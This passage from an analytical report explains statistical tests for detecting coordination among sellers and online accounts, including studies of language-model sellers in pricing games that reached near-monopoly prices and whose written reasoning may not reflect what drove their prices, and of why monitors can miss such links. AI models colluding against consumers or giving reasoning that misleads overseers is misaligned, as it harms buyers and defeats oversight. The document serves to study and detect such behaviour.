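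Many links fail such a check. Kim and colleagues looked for leaders and followers among 554 economics markets on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. They ran Granger tests on 60 days of prices at a time and picked the 20 strongest pairs. Over the next 30 days, whenever the leading market in a pair moved sharply, they bet that the other would follow. Across 18 such periods they won 51.4 percent of their bets, little better than chance. Some of the links were probably flukes, as expected with so many pairs. Kim and colleagues then had a language model re-rank the top 100 pairs by whether a plausible mechanism connected the two events. The win rate rose to 54.5 percent, and the average loss on a losing bet fell from $649 to $347.

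### Nonlinear reactions and third sellers

The regressions above assume that B's response is proportional to A's price. Transfer entropy drops that assumption. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it in 2000 as a measure of how much one series' past reduces uncertainty about another's next value. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest version, with one lag of each series:

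T(A→B) = H(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ)

H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero.

Suppose A's price is high or low with equal probability in each round. B switches between high and low if A's current price is high, and keeps its price the same if A's is low. Given only B's current price, its next price is equally likely to be high or low, which is one bit of uncertainty. Adding A's current price determines B's next price exactly, so the transfer entropy from A to B is one bit. A linear Granger test would detect no influence, because A's high prices are followed equally often by high and low prices from B.

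A case like this also shows why the word "transfer" can mislead. In an example from *Information Flows?* (2015), the transfer entropy from one series to another is one bit per step, but the first series' past alone does not help predict the second. The prediction requires both pasts, so the bit does not simply pass from one series to the other.

Switching to transfer entropy gains nothing when the data follow a joint normal distribution. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that the two measures then differ only by a factor of 2. The reduction from 120 to 108 in the worked example corresponds to a transfer entropy of about 0.08 bits. The same paper warns that testing the significance of a transfer entropy estimate is likely to be hard, whereas the Granger statistic has a known distribution in large samples. Transfer entropy also needs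 far more data. If an auditor sorts each seller's prices into ten bands, there are 1,000 possible combinations of A's current price, B's current price and B's next price. The auditor must estimate how often each combination occurs, and a game of 300 rounds provides only 299 observations.

Another problem is that a third seller can create a false link between two others. Suppose B reacts to A and C reacts to B, but C ignores A. A's price two rounds ago will still help predict C's current price, so a test of only A and C will show a link. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that transfer entropy computed pair by pair can produce many links that don't exist in the real network. To avoid this, the auditor can condition on B by adding its past prices to both regressions before testing whether A's past prices help predict C's.

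With many sellers and lags, however, conditioning on everything uses up data and makes real links harder to detect. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) introduces PCMCI+, which conditions on a smaller set. For each seller, the method first finds which past prices, the seller's own or its rivals', are still associated with the seller's current price after controlling for the strongest other candidates. It then tests each possible link while holding constant the past prices selected for both sellers. It can also test for links within a single round, though it can't always determine their direction.

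The second step matters because a seller's price is usually close to its own previous price. In one of Runge's simulations, this persistence caused an older method to miss a true link at a lag of one step and report a false link at a lag of two, so an auditor would have found the right pair with the wrong delay. PCMCI+ still assumes there are no unobserved common causes, so it can rule out a third seller's influence only if the auditor has that seller's prices.

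### Granger networks among language models

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) applied these tests to pricing games between language models, in an experiment separate from Lee's four-seller markets. They tested three proprietary models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and six smaller open models. Two or three sellers, all running on the same model, set prices simultaneously for 300 rounds. Each seller saw its own and its rivals' last prices and its total profit so far, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing a price. In half of the three-seller games the instructions emphasised long-run profit, and in the other half they added that a lower price might attract customers.

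Lee and Park wanted to know whether an overseer could detect collusion by reading the sellers' reasoning. To check the reasoning against behaviour, they used Granger tests as a separate measure of who was influencing whom. They ran eight models six times each with three sellers, leaving out Gemma 9B. Three sellers form six ordered pairs, such as A to B and B to A. For each pair, they tested up to five lags at the 5 percent level and drew an arrow if the result was significant. In a "complete" network, all six arrows are present. In a "star", one seller's past helps to predict both of the others.

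| Model | Average Δ, three sellers | Most common network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | star (4 of 6 runs) |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | complete (5 of 6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | star (3 of 6) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | star (5 of 6) |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.55 | mixed (3 of 6) |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −0.59 | star (3 of 6) |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.68 | star (3 of 6) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.57 | star (5 of 6) |

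GPT-5 was the only model to produce a complete network, which it did in five of its six runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Δ, but in the run that Lee and Park chose as representative, only one of the six links was significant. The networks did not distinguish collusive markets from others. The star was the most common pattern both for Sonnet and for Llama, whose sellers mostly priced below cost.

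Sonnet also had the highest Δ in the two-seller games, at a reported 0.98 against GPT-5's 0.56, but these figures are probably too high. Some rounds score 1.16, although Δ cannot exceed 1 by definition. The paper uses a competitive profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, but its stated demand settings imply about 0.223 and 0.337. Using those values, Sonnet's Δ would be about 0.79 and GPT-5's about 0.30. The paper's three-seller benchmarks are close to what its demand settings imply.

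The network labels need some caution too. Lee and Park class Sonnet's single link as a star, although their definition requires one seller to be linked to both of the others. They report that three of Llama's runs had no links, but also count five of its six runs as stars. Since they ran six tests per run, Sonnet's one link could be a false positive.

GPT-5's six links may overstate the number of direct reactions. Lee and Park used PCMCI+ only in the two-seller games. With three sellers, they tested each pair without including the third seller's prices, so if B followed A and C followed B, the test could have added a link from A to C. In the GPT-5 run whose prices they plot, a price war broke out mid-game and prices then partly recovered. Large swings like these can violate the stationarity assumption, which Lee and Park do not report checking.

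Hidden common causes are less of a concern here because costs were fixed, demand had no random shocks, and the log contains everything the sellers saw. An auditor of a real market couldn't count on any of these conditions.

### How a steady price hides a link

Sonnet's network may be so sparse because its prices were steady. The plotted price paths show that they settled close to the monopoly level within the first 20 rounds and stayed there. Lee and Park don't test this explanation, so it is an inference, but there are general reasons to expect steady prices to produce fewer links.

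Granger noted that if a series can be predicted exactly from its own past, no other series can count as its cause under his definition. A constant price is the simplest example. The seller's own past prices already predict it perfectly, so a rival's past prices cannot improve the forecast, even if the seller would cut its price as soon as the rival did.

Profnath, one of the two textbook sellers that Eisen described, only reacted to its rival, bordeebook. But bordeebook's price was always a fixed multiple of profnath's previous one, so profnath's new price was also a fixed multiple of its own last price. Each seller's past prices therefore predicted its next price perfectly. A Granger test on those days would have found no link in either direction, even though the two programs' prices depended on each other almost completely.

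The problem also arises when prices are less regular, as real prices usually are. Suppose B adds 50 cents to its price for every dollar that A added in the previous round, and B's price also typically varies by 5 cents for reasons unrelated to A. If A's price typically varies by 10 cents, A's influence moves B's price by about 5 cents. Leaving A out of the regression then doubles the squared error, and any reasonable test will find the link. If B follows the same rule but A's price varies by only 1 cent, leaving A out raises the squared error by about 1 percent. With 295 rounds and five lags, the increase must be about 4 percent to count as significant, so the test would usually miss the link.

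Price matching weakens the test in a second way. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, analyse a linear system of two series in which only one influences the other. They first define the size of the true response, which compares how far a typical movement in the first series moves the second with the second's own noise. They then prove that

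measured Granger effect = true response × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two series at the same moment. At a correlation of 0.9, the Granger measure captures 19 percent of the response, and at 0.99 only 2 percent. This happens because B's last price and A's last price are then nearly the same number. When the auditor drops A from the regression, B's own past takes over most of A's predictive value. The more closely two sellers match each other's prices, the less of their mutual influence the test attributes to either of them.

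Conditioning on more series can only increase this loss. Cattafesta and colleagues applied their method to scans of activity in 80 brain regions in ten people. On average, the Granger measure was 39 percent below the true response when they accounted only for the receiving region's own past, and 73 percent below when they also accounted for all the other regions. An auditor who adds a third seller's prices removes some false links but makes some real ones harder to find.

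Transfer entropy has the same limitation. Schreiber simulated a chain of units in which each one influenced the next. At one strength of influence, the units settled into a fixed two-step alternation, so the state of one revealed the state of its neighbour exactly. At another strength, they stopped changing. The transfer entropy was zero in both cases, although each unit could still influence the next. Schreiber regarded zero as the right answer because no new information was passing between the units, but an auditor wants to know how the other sellers would respond if one changed its behaviour.

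Some language models kept their prices similarly steady in Lee's four-seller experiment. After round 30, Claude sellers changed their prices in 3 percent of rounds and Gemini sellers in 8 percent, compared with 23 percent for GPT and 27 percent for DeepSeek. About two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price again, so a Granger regression on their later rounds would have no price variation to explain.

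Lee estimated how much each model changed its price in response to the previous round's gap between its own price and its cheapest rival's, but did not run Granger tests. The figures below combine all the markets each model took part in.

| Model | Price change per dollar of gap, rounds 2–30 | Price change per dollar of gap, rounds 31–200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.41 | $0.05 |
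| DeepSeek Flash | $0.35 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.12 | $0.02 |
| gpt-5-nano | $0.07 | $0.05 |

Gemini sellers reacted to their rivals more strongly than any other model's sellers while prices were still falling, but hardly at all once prices had settled. A test on the later rounds alone could easily miss how the sellers arrived at those prices. In those rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers seldom cut their prices even when a rival undercut them, so a lack of provocation cannot fully explain the weak reactions, and these sellers could hardly have been deterring one another from cutting prices.

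### A missing link and a competitive market

A missing link can therefore mean that B ignores A, that A hardly moved, or that the two moved so closely together that the regression could not separate their effects. Only the first is evidence against coordination, and only against coordination through reactions to visible prices. Sellers whose owners have agreed on a fixed price, for example, do not need to react to one another.

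Steady prices could also explain a mismatch that Lee and Park found in Sonnet. Each Sonnet seller mentioned both of its rivals in its written reasoning, but the representative run's prices showed only one of the six possible links. Lee and Park take mismatches like this as evidence that Sonnet's reasoning did not accurately describe what drove its prices. But the reasoning may have been accurate if the prices were simply too steady to show an influence. The reasoning is also weak evidence of influence, because Lee and Park counted a rival as mentioned if a seller referred to it in as few as about 5 of 300 rounds.

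Steady prices are unlikely to explain all of Sonnet's results. In the three runs with the profit-focused instructions, its Δ averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, a spread that wide means at least one run earned less than the competitive profit on average, so not all three followed the steady near-monopoly path. Lee and Park could check the explanation by comparing each run's price variation with the number of links they found in it.

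Competitive sellers produce links whenever they adjust to one another, so treating a dense network as a sign of collusion is the opposite mistake. In the last section's two-seller example, if the slow seller's price varies from week to week, a long enough record will show a clear link from it to the fast seller, even though the fast seller is only choosing its most profitable reply. Lee's GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits, but because they matched their rivals, they would tend to produce links in every direction.

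When a test finds no link, an auditor should therefore report how much each seller's price moved, and should test the period before prices settled separately. That period may be too short to help much. In the first 30 rounds of a game, five lags leave 25 usable rounds to estimate 11 coefficients. Adding a rival's past prices must then cut the squared error by just over half to be significant, compared with about 4 percent over the full 300 rounds. Using a single lag lowers the 30-round requirement to 14 percent, but the auditor must then assume that sellers respond within one round.

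## Event studies and structural breaks: what changes when the software or the rules change

A Granger test reveals little when prices are steady, but new software or a new law can force sellers to change their behaviour. An event study compares behaviour before and after an event with a known date against an estimate of what would have happened without it. The event might be a new regulation, the installation of pricing software, the retraining of a learning algorithm, or a moderator's deletions on a shared wiki. If nobody recorded the date, an auditor can look for a structural break, a date at which the process generating the data changes abruptly.

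### Before-and-after comparisons

Suppose some petrol stations in a region install pricing software in the same week (week 0) and others never do. The table shows each group's average margin (price minus taxes and wholesale cost) in cents a litre.

| Week | With software | Without software | Gap | Gap relative to week −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| −2 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
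| −1 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0 (reference) |
| 0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The stations with software had an average margin about 1.3 cents higher in the last three weeks than in the first three. The other stations' margin rose too, by about 0.6 cents, so something else was probably happening across the region. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the software accounts for the remaining 0.7 cents.

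The event-study regression makes the same comparison week by week:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σ βₖDᵢₜ(k) + error

yᵢₜ is the margin of station i in week t. αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between stations, such as a location beside a motorway, and γₜ absorbs anything that moves all the stations' margins in the same week. Dᵢₜ(k) is 1 if week t is k weeks after station i installed the software, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every week except the reference week, −1. Each βₖ is the figure in the last column of the table.

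The coefficients for the weeks before the event show whether the gap was already changing. In the example they are 0.0 and 0.1, so the gap was stable. If they had been −0.8 and −0.4, the gap would already have been widening by 0.4 cents a week, and most of the later increase would look like a continuation of that trend. Even a flat trend can't rule out a second change in the same week. For example, a manager might install the software and also stop matching a cheap neighbour's prices.

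The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the event, which is hard to ensure when sellers react to one another. If stations with software raise their prices and nearby stations follow, the comparison group's margin rises too and the estimate of the software's effect is too small. Stations in a distant town avoid this problem, but local conditions there may differ.

### Finding a date that nobody recorded

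Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied whether pricing software had raised margins at German petrol stations. They had no record of which stations used the software or when they had started, so they inferred the dates with a Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR) test, which checks each candidate date for a structural break.

Suppose that over ten weeks a station changed its price this many times a day on average:

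6, 7, 6, 5, 6, 9, 8, 9, 10, 9

For each candidate week, the auditor splits the record in two and averages each part separately. An F-statistic, like the one in a Granger test, measures how much better the two averages fit than a single average for all ten weeks. With a split at week 6, the averages are 6 and 9, and the sum of squared errors falls from 26.5 to 4. Two averages fitted to ten observations leave 8 degrees of freedom, so F = (26.5 − 4) / (4 / 8) = 45.

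| New level starts in week | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 0.8 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

The QLR statistic is the largest of these values, 45, and week 6 is the best candidate for the break.

The largest of many F-statistics is more likely to be high by chance, so it needs a higher threshold. If an auditor picks one date in advance and nothing has changed, F exceeds about 3.8 only 5 percent of the time in a long record. Assad and colleagues used a threshold of 8.68 for the largest F across the middle 70 percent of the record. They left out the first and last 15 percent because a split there leaves few observations on one side.

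The test returns a best date even if the change was gradual. If the number of price changes rises in a straight line, the best split is exactly halfway through the record, although nothing special happened then.

A break can also mark the start or end of a cartel. Harrington and Imhof (2022), in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, describe auctions in which Mexico's largest public health provider bought generic drugs. The price of insulin was high and steady across auctions, then suddenly became much lower and more variable when a cartel collapsed. A lasting change in demand or input prices can also cause a break, so they treat a break only as a reason to investigate.

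Some cartels have more than one break. Harrington and Imhof also describe a Japanese market for road-paving contracts in which the winning bid was between 91 and 95 percent of the permitted maximum in 123 of 139 auctions and equalled the permitted minimum in the other 16. The cartel had repeatedly switched to competition and back, so no single date separates collusion from competition.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

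German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. Assad and colleagues used these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018 and calculated three weekly measures for each station:

- the number of price changes
- their average size
- the response time, meaning the average delay between a price change by the nearest rival and the station's own next change

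The analysis counted only rivals of another brand within a kilometre. The response-time test controlled for the number of price changes, because frequent changes shorten delays on their own.

Assad and colleagues classified a station as having adopted pricing software if at least two of its three measures had their best-candidate breaks within four weeks of each other, and 3,323 stations met this criterion. More than half of the inferred adoption dates fell in spring or summer 2017, and a trade magazine had reported that software from the Danish company a2i became available in Germany that summer. The number of price changes rose from about 6 a day to 9 at stations with a break in that measure. Response times fell from about 64 minutes to 54 at stations where they had a break.

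Assad and colleagues then estimated how margins, which averaged about 8.3 cents a litre, changed after adoption. They treated each postcode as a market and compared stations that had competitors in their postcode with stations that had none.

| Stations | Change in average margin, cents a litre | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adopters | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no competitor in the postcode | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
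| Adopters with competitors in the postcode | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station markets, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station markets, both adopt | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Margins rose by about 38 percent when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing algorithms, but did not clearly change when only one did. The increase took time to appear. In markets with two adopters, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last estimate was significant at the 5 percent level. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned to collude tacitly, as learning algorithms had done in simulations.

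The final version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), extends the result to three-station markets, where margins also rose only if all the stations adopted. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the final version no longer used the size of price changes to identify adopters. It added measures of how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. About 20 percent of stations now counted as adopters. Their margins rose by about 15 percent, and by almost 40 percent where every station in a small market had adopted. The estimate for all adopters was more sensitive to the choice of measures than the estimate for markets where every station adopted, although that estimate also rose, from 28 percent in Assad and colleagues' September 2020 draft.

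### Did the breaks identify adopters?

No customer list exists to check the inferred adopters against. a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany, contrary to the advertising in the trade magazine. Harrington (2024) nevertheless describes its software as widely adopted there. Other vendors had German customers, but the summer of 2017, chosen to mark a2i's launch, is a less convincing starting date if a2i never launched in Germany.

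The clustering of breaks in mid-2017 is weaker support than it first appears. Of 13,022 stations tested, 12,919 had a significant break in their number of price changes. New software is unlikely to explain every one of so many breaks, so the whole market was probably changing. The Bundeskartellamt's figures also show price changes becoming far more frequent between 2014 and 2024. If the number of changes was rising steadily, the test would put the break at the midpoint of the record, which for January 2016 to December 2018 is the start of July 2017. A steady rise would also produce the single peak that Assad and colleagues generally found in the F-statistics.

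Assad and colleagues required breaks in at least two measures within four weeks, to filter out stations that had changed for reasons other than adopting pricing software, but coincidences can also pass this filter. The test considered about 109 candidate weeks. If the best break dates for two measures fell independently and evenly across those weeks, they would be within four weeks of each other about 8 percent of the time. With three measures, at least one pair would be that close about 23 percent of the time. The third measure, response time, was available for only the 5,646 stations with a nearby rival and enough data. Applying the 23 percent rate to those stations and the 8 percent rate to the rest of the roughly 13,000 tested gives about 1,900 false adopters, compared with the 3,323 adopters the test identified. The breaks coincided more often than chance would produce, but many of the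 supposed adopters may not have installed the software. They report similar effects on margins with a two-week window and when they required breaks in both petrol and diesel prices.

A related problem is that Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from the same behaviour whose effects they wanted to study. Suppose two station managers begin to watch each other closely and match price changes. Both stations' response times and numbers of price changes could break in the same month, and the study would count both stations as having adopted software. Assad and colleagues give two reasons to think this was uncommon. Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, about 390 had only one station that ever counted as an adopter, and only about 30 had two stations that appeared to adopt in the same month. The results did not change when they dropped those 30 markets, or when they left response times out of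 the definition of adoption.

Wrong dates could also explain the delay before margins rose. Suppose software raises margins by 3 cents as soon as both stations have it. If half of the markets had it from the inferred date and the other half got it a year later, the average increase would be 1.5 cents in the first year and 3 cents after that. The estimates would show a gradual rise even though no algorithm had learned anything. The estimate for the period after the first year is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. About 100 markets ever had two adopters, and only those where both had adopted by late 2017 could contribute to this estimate.

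### Stations that chose to adopt

Adoption was not random, even if the breaks identified it correctly. In 2016, before most of the inferred adoption dates, future adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition than other stations. A simple comparison that controlled for lasting differences between stations found almost no effect of adoption on margins. The results in the table depend on an instrumental variable.

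An instrumental variable influences whether a station adopts the software but has no other connection to the station's margin. Assad and colleagues used the share of the same brand's other stations that had adopted it. They reasoned that head offices pay for training and equipment, and make these decisions for the whole brand regardless of conditions at any one station. When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 points. The estimate uses only the variation in adoption that this share predicts.

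The weakness of this approach is that a head office can influence its stations' pricing in ways other than supporting new software. The exact three-hour delay between Shell and Aral before 2011 suggested that head offices set pricing policy across whole networks. If a brand told all its stations in 2017 to change prices more often and keep higher margins, their measures would show structural breaks at the same time and their margins would rise, with or without new software.

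Assad and colleagues also used the speed and reliability of local broadband, which the software probably needs, as an instrument and found similar but somewhat larger effects. When they used the adoption share of an unrelated brand, they found no effect, as they should have. They also point out that margins did not clearly rise at stations without a local competitor, where a brand-wide policy of higher margins should have raised them as well. But the estimate for those stations is imprecise. The difference between it and the estimate for stations with competitors is 0.6 cents, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the two effects could easily be equal. The comparison between one and two adopters is therefore stronger evidence that competition mattered.

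Assad and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because the tests probably missed some adopters. Missed adopters would lower the estimate from a simple comparison, since they raise the average margin of the group that supposedly lacks the software, but they can raise an estimate that uses an instrument. Suppose that support from head office actually leads 40 percent of a brand's stations to adopt the software and raises the brand's average margin by 0.4 cents. The effect per adopter is 0.4 / 0.40, or 1 cent. If the break tests find only half of the adopters, the estimate doubles to 0.4 / 0.20, or 2 cents.

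### Germany's noon rule

The noon rule limits German petrol stations to one price increase a day but lets them cut prices at any time. It avoids most of these problems because it started on a known date, 1 April 2026, and no station could choose whether to adopt it. Before the rule, stations changed prices more than 20 times a day, with seven or eight peaks. A government review reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* found that the number of daily changes had fallen to six or seven, but that fuel had probably not become cheaper.

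Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, a study from the research institute ZEW and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, analysed about 15,000 stations over a symmetric 28-day window around the change, from 18 March to 15 April. They calculated margins by subtracting taxes and a three-day average of wholesale prices in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading area. The rule covered the whole country from the same day, so there was no untreated group. They used an interrupted time series, in which the period before the event supplies the estimate of what would have happened without it:

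marginᵢₜ = αᵢ + β₁Postₜ + β₂Trendₜ + β₃(Postₜ × Trendₜ) + controls + error

Postₜ is 0 before 1 April and 1 from that day on, and Trendₜ counts the days. The coefficient β₂ is the daily trend before the rule, β₁ is the jump when it started, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The controls cover weekdays, public holidays and school holidays.

Jung and colleagues summarise the result as a rise in petrol margins of 5 to 6 cents a litre. Their estimates ranged from 5.7 to 6.4 cents, depending on the controls. With all the controls, the 95 percent interval was about 3.2 to 8.3 cents. The corresponding estimate for diesel was 2.3 cents, with an interval of about −2.6 to 7.3, which is consistent with either no effect or one as large as for petrol.

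A second regression estimated a separate coefficient for each day, relative to 31 March. Before the rule, petrol margins stayed within about 2 cents of their 31 March level. They rose as soon as the rule took effect, peaked at about 8 cents above that level within the first week, and then settled at slightly below 6 cents above it. The first week included Easter, which may have exaggerated the peak. Two weeks of data after the change are too few to show whether the effect kept fading. Diesel margins had moved between about −15 and +5 cents before the rule, so there was no stable baseline for measuring a change.

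*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, another evaluation, from the research institute RWI, used a Bayesian structural time series model. Such a model is fitted to a series before an event and projected forward to estimate what would have happened without it. The paper found that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents and had no discernible effect on diesel. If the RWI figure refers to the pump price, which includes 19 percent value-added tax, the comparable estimate from Jung and colleagues is about 7 to 8 cents rather than 5.7 to 6.4, so the two petrol estimates are further apart than they look.

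### An oil shock and no comparison group

The rule took effect a month after the outbreak of the Iran war, which had sharply raised oil prices. Subtracting wholesale prices from retail prices removes much of this shock, but stations do not pass on cost changes immediately. If wholesale petrol falls by 6 cents in a week and stations have lowered their prices by only 2 cents so far, their margins have grown by 4 cents without any change in the rules. A three-day average allows for only a short delay.

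The large number of stations does little to solve this problem. Jung and colleagues had more than 420,000 daily observations for petrol, but they covered only 29 days, and every station faced the same war and came under the new rule on the same date. Their standard errors allowed for shared daily shocks, but a slower disturbance lasting the whole two weeks after 1 April would still look like an effect of the rule. The RWI estimate cannot rule this out either, because both evaluations use prices from a period of war to predict what April prices would have been without the rule.

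Stations in a neighbouring country whose pricing rules did not change could serve as a comparison group. If their petrol margins also rose by 6 cents in early April, the oil shock would be the more likely explanation. If their margins stayed flat, the evidence that the noon rule raised margins would be much stronger, provided no other policy changed there at the same time.

The figures are also the prices stations posted, not what drivers paid. After the reform, petrol was cheapest in the late morning and most expensive between noon and 4 p.m. The average margin weights every hour equally, so it overstates the cost to drivers who switched to filling up in the morning. Drivers who can't choose when to stop may pay a higher margin than the average.

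### Why higher margins do not prove coordination

If the noon rule did raise petrol margins by 6 cents, it could have done so by making coordination easier, since all stations now raise their prices at the same predictable time. But the rule also gives a station acting alone a reason to start high. Suppose the station doesn't yet know whether the best afternoon price will be €2.00 or €2.10. Before the reform, it could start at €2.00 and raise the price later. Under the new rule, if it starts at €2.00, it can't go higher until noon the next day, but if it starts at €2.10, it can still cut. The average price can therefore rise even if no station expects its rivals to cooperate.

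Margins rose about 0.8 cents more at stations of the smallest brands than at stations of the largest. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that the big companies used the rule to coordinate. However, smaller sellers could also benefit from following a coordinated increase, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the big brands held back because they feared attention from regulators.

The software study has more evidence about the cause, because Assad and colleagues looked at how stations responded to each other. When both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software, they were 18 percentage points more likely to match each other's price cuts within five minutes, but no more likely to match price increases. Matching a cut that quickly removes most of the gain from making it, so this pattern fits tacit collusion.

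They also measured how often the station that was usually more expensive became the cheaper one for a day. In markets without adopters, this happened on about 10 percent of days. When both stations adopted, the estimated drop was 13 percentage points, and 21 points after a year. A rate of 10 percent cannot fall by more than 10 points, so the size of these estimates is unreliable even if undercutting did become rarer.

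Better forecasting of demand or costs could raise margins without weakening competition, but it should also help a station that adopts the software alone. Brown and MacKay's model of fast and slow sellers also explains higher prices without collusion, but it predicts them even when only one of two competitors has faster software. In such markets, Assad and colleagues found no significant change in the other station's margin. The algorithms may also never have learned to compete properly. Assad and colleagues argue that margins would then have been high from the start, but this argument depends on the delay between adoption and the rise in margins, and wrong adoption dates could have produced that delay.

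The two stations might also have used the same vendor, which could have coordinated them without the algorithms learning to collude. Harrington proposes testing whether firms coordinated their adoption of a third party's pricing software by checking whether the adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters. Assad and colleagues could not see which software any station used, and recommend that competition authorities conduct a census. Records of each station's vendor and installation date would replace the inferred dates and show whether margins rose only where competitors shared a vendor.

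## Tests on activity logs from shared environments

The activity log of a shared wiki or forum may record only which account acted, where and when, with nothing comparable to the size of a price change. An auditor could count each account's actions per time interval and run a Granger test on the counts, but most accounts act in short bursts separated by long silences, so nearly every count would be zero. Other methods work directly on the exact times of events.

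### The Hawkes process

A Hawkes process, which A. G. Hawkes introduced in 1971, is a model of events that make further events more likely. Each agent has a baseline rate of action, and every recent action by another agent adds a temporary boost. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours*, give agent i's rate at time t as

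λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ κ(t − tⱼ)

Here μᵢ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all earlier actions. αᵢⱼ is the boost that an action by agent j gives to agent i, and κ is a function that shrinks as more time passes after the action at time tⱼ.

Suppose agents A and B edit the same wiki, each with a baseline of 0.4 edits an hour. An edit by either adds 2 edits an hour to the other's rate, and the boost fades as e^(−s/15), where s is the number of minutes since the edit. After a night with no edits, A edits at 10:00 and again at 10:15.

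| Time | B's rate, edits an hour |
| --- | --- |
| Just before 10:00 | 0.40 |
| Just after 10:00 | 2.40 |
| Just before 10:15 | 1.14 |
| Just after 10:15 | 3.14 |
| 10:30 | 1.41 |
| 11:15 | 0.45 |

Each boost produces an average of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 extra edits in total. Each agent's long-run rate λ therefore satisfies λ = 0.4 + 0.5λ, which gives 0.8 edits an hour, and half of all edits are responses to the other agent. If the boost were 4 edits an hour, each edit would trigger one more on average and activity would grow without limit.

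An auditor starts with the recorded times and looks for the values of μ and α that make them most probable. Suppose A edits once, and B edits five minutes later and then not again within the hour. This is 2.8 times as probable with the boost as at the baseline rate alone. An hour in which B does not reply is 0.61 times as probable. These ratios multiply, so ten hours with such a reply and ten without one are together about 220 times as probable with the boost.

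That comparison assumes a constant baseline. If both agents are busier in the morning, the busy period may look like influence. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (Mossel and Sridhar, 2026) addresses this by comparing how often B acts shortly after A with how often A acts shortly after B. A slow change in both agents' activity affects the two counts equally, so it cancels out.

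Mutual influence can also cancel out in these counts. In the wiki example, A triggers B as often as B triggers A, so the two counts are equal even though half the edits are responses. Mossel and Sridhar therefore also count sequences of three. With these two agents, the order A, B, A is more common than A, A, B, because each edit tends to prompt the other agent to edit next. Mossel and Sridhar prove that counting both pairs and triples is enough to recover the network of influence with high probability, if the record is long enough and each agent is influenced by only a few others. The proof requires baselines to change smoothly, so a sudden outside event that reaches A minutes before B could still make the test give a wrong result.

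### Finding troll accounts from timestamps

Sharma and colleagues applied point-process models of this kind to Twitter accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Their data contained 312 of these troll accounts and 1,713 ordinary accounts that had discussed the election. The models received only account numbers and timestamps, in sequences that each started with a post and continued with other accounts' replies and shares.

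The researchers compared their neural network, AMDN-HAGE, with a plain Hawkes process and a method that groups accounts by how often they share content together. AMDN-HAGE learns how past events affect the next one while sorting accounts into groups. None of the three methods was given labels showing which accounts were trolls.

| Method | Flagged accounts that were trolls | Trolls that the method flagged |
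| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared content | 21% | 51% |
| Hawkes process | 39% | 37% |
| AMDN-HAGE | 94% | 56% |

The Hawkes process did better than flagging accounts at random, which would have been right 15 percent of the time, but it still produced more false positives than correct flags. Results were much better when the researchers trained a classifier on accounts already known to be trolls or ordinary users. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, was 0.75 with features from the Hawkes process and 0.77 with features from AMDN-HAGE. The fitted influences evidently contained most of the useful information, but extracting it required labelled examples.

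In the neural model, influence was stronger between pairs of trolls than between other pairs, and it faded faster. But coordinated accounts do not always act close together in time. Sharma and colleagues show examples from a second dataset, about COVID-19, in which the delay ranged from under six hours to more than half a week. A test that counted only actions within an hour of each other would miss them.

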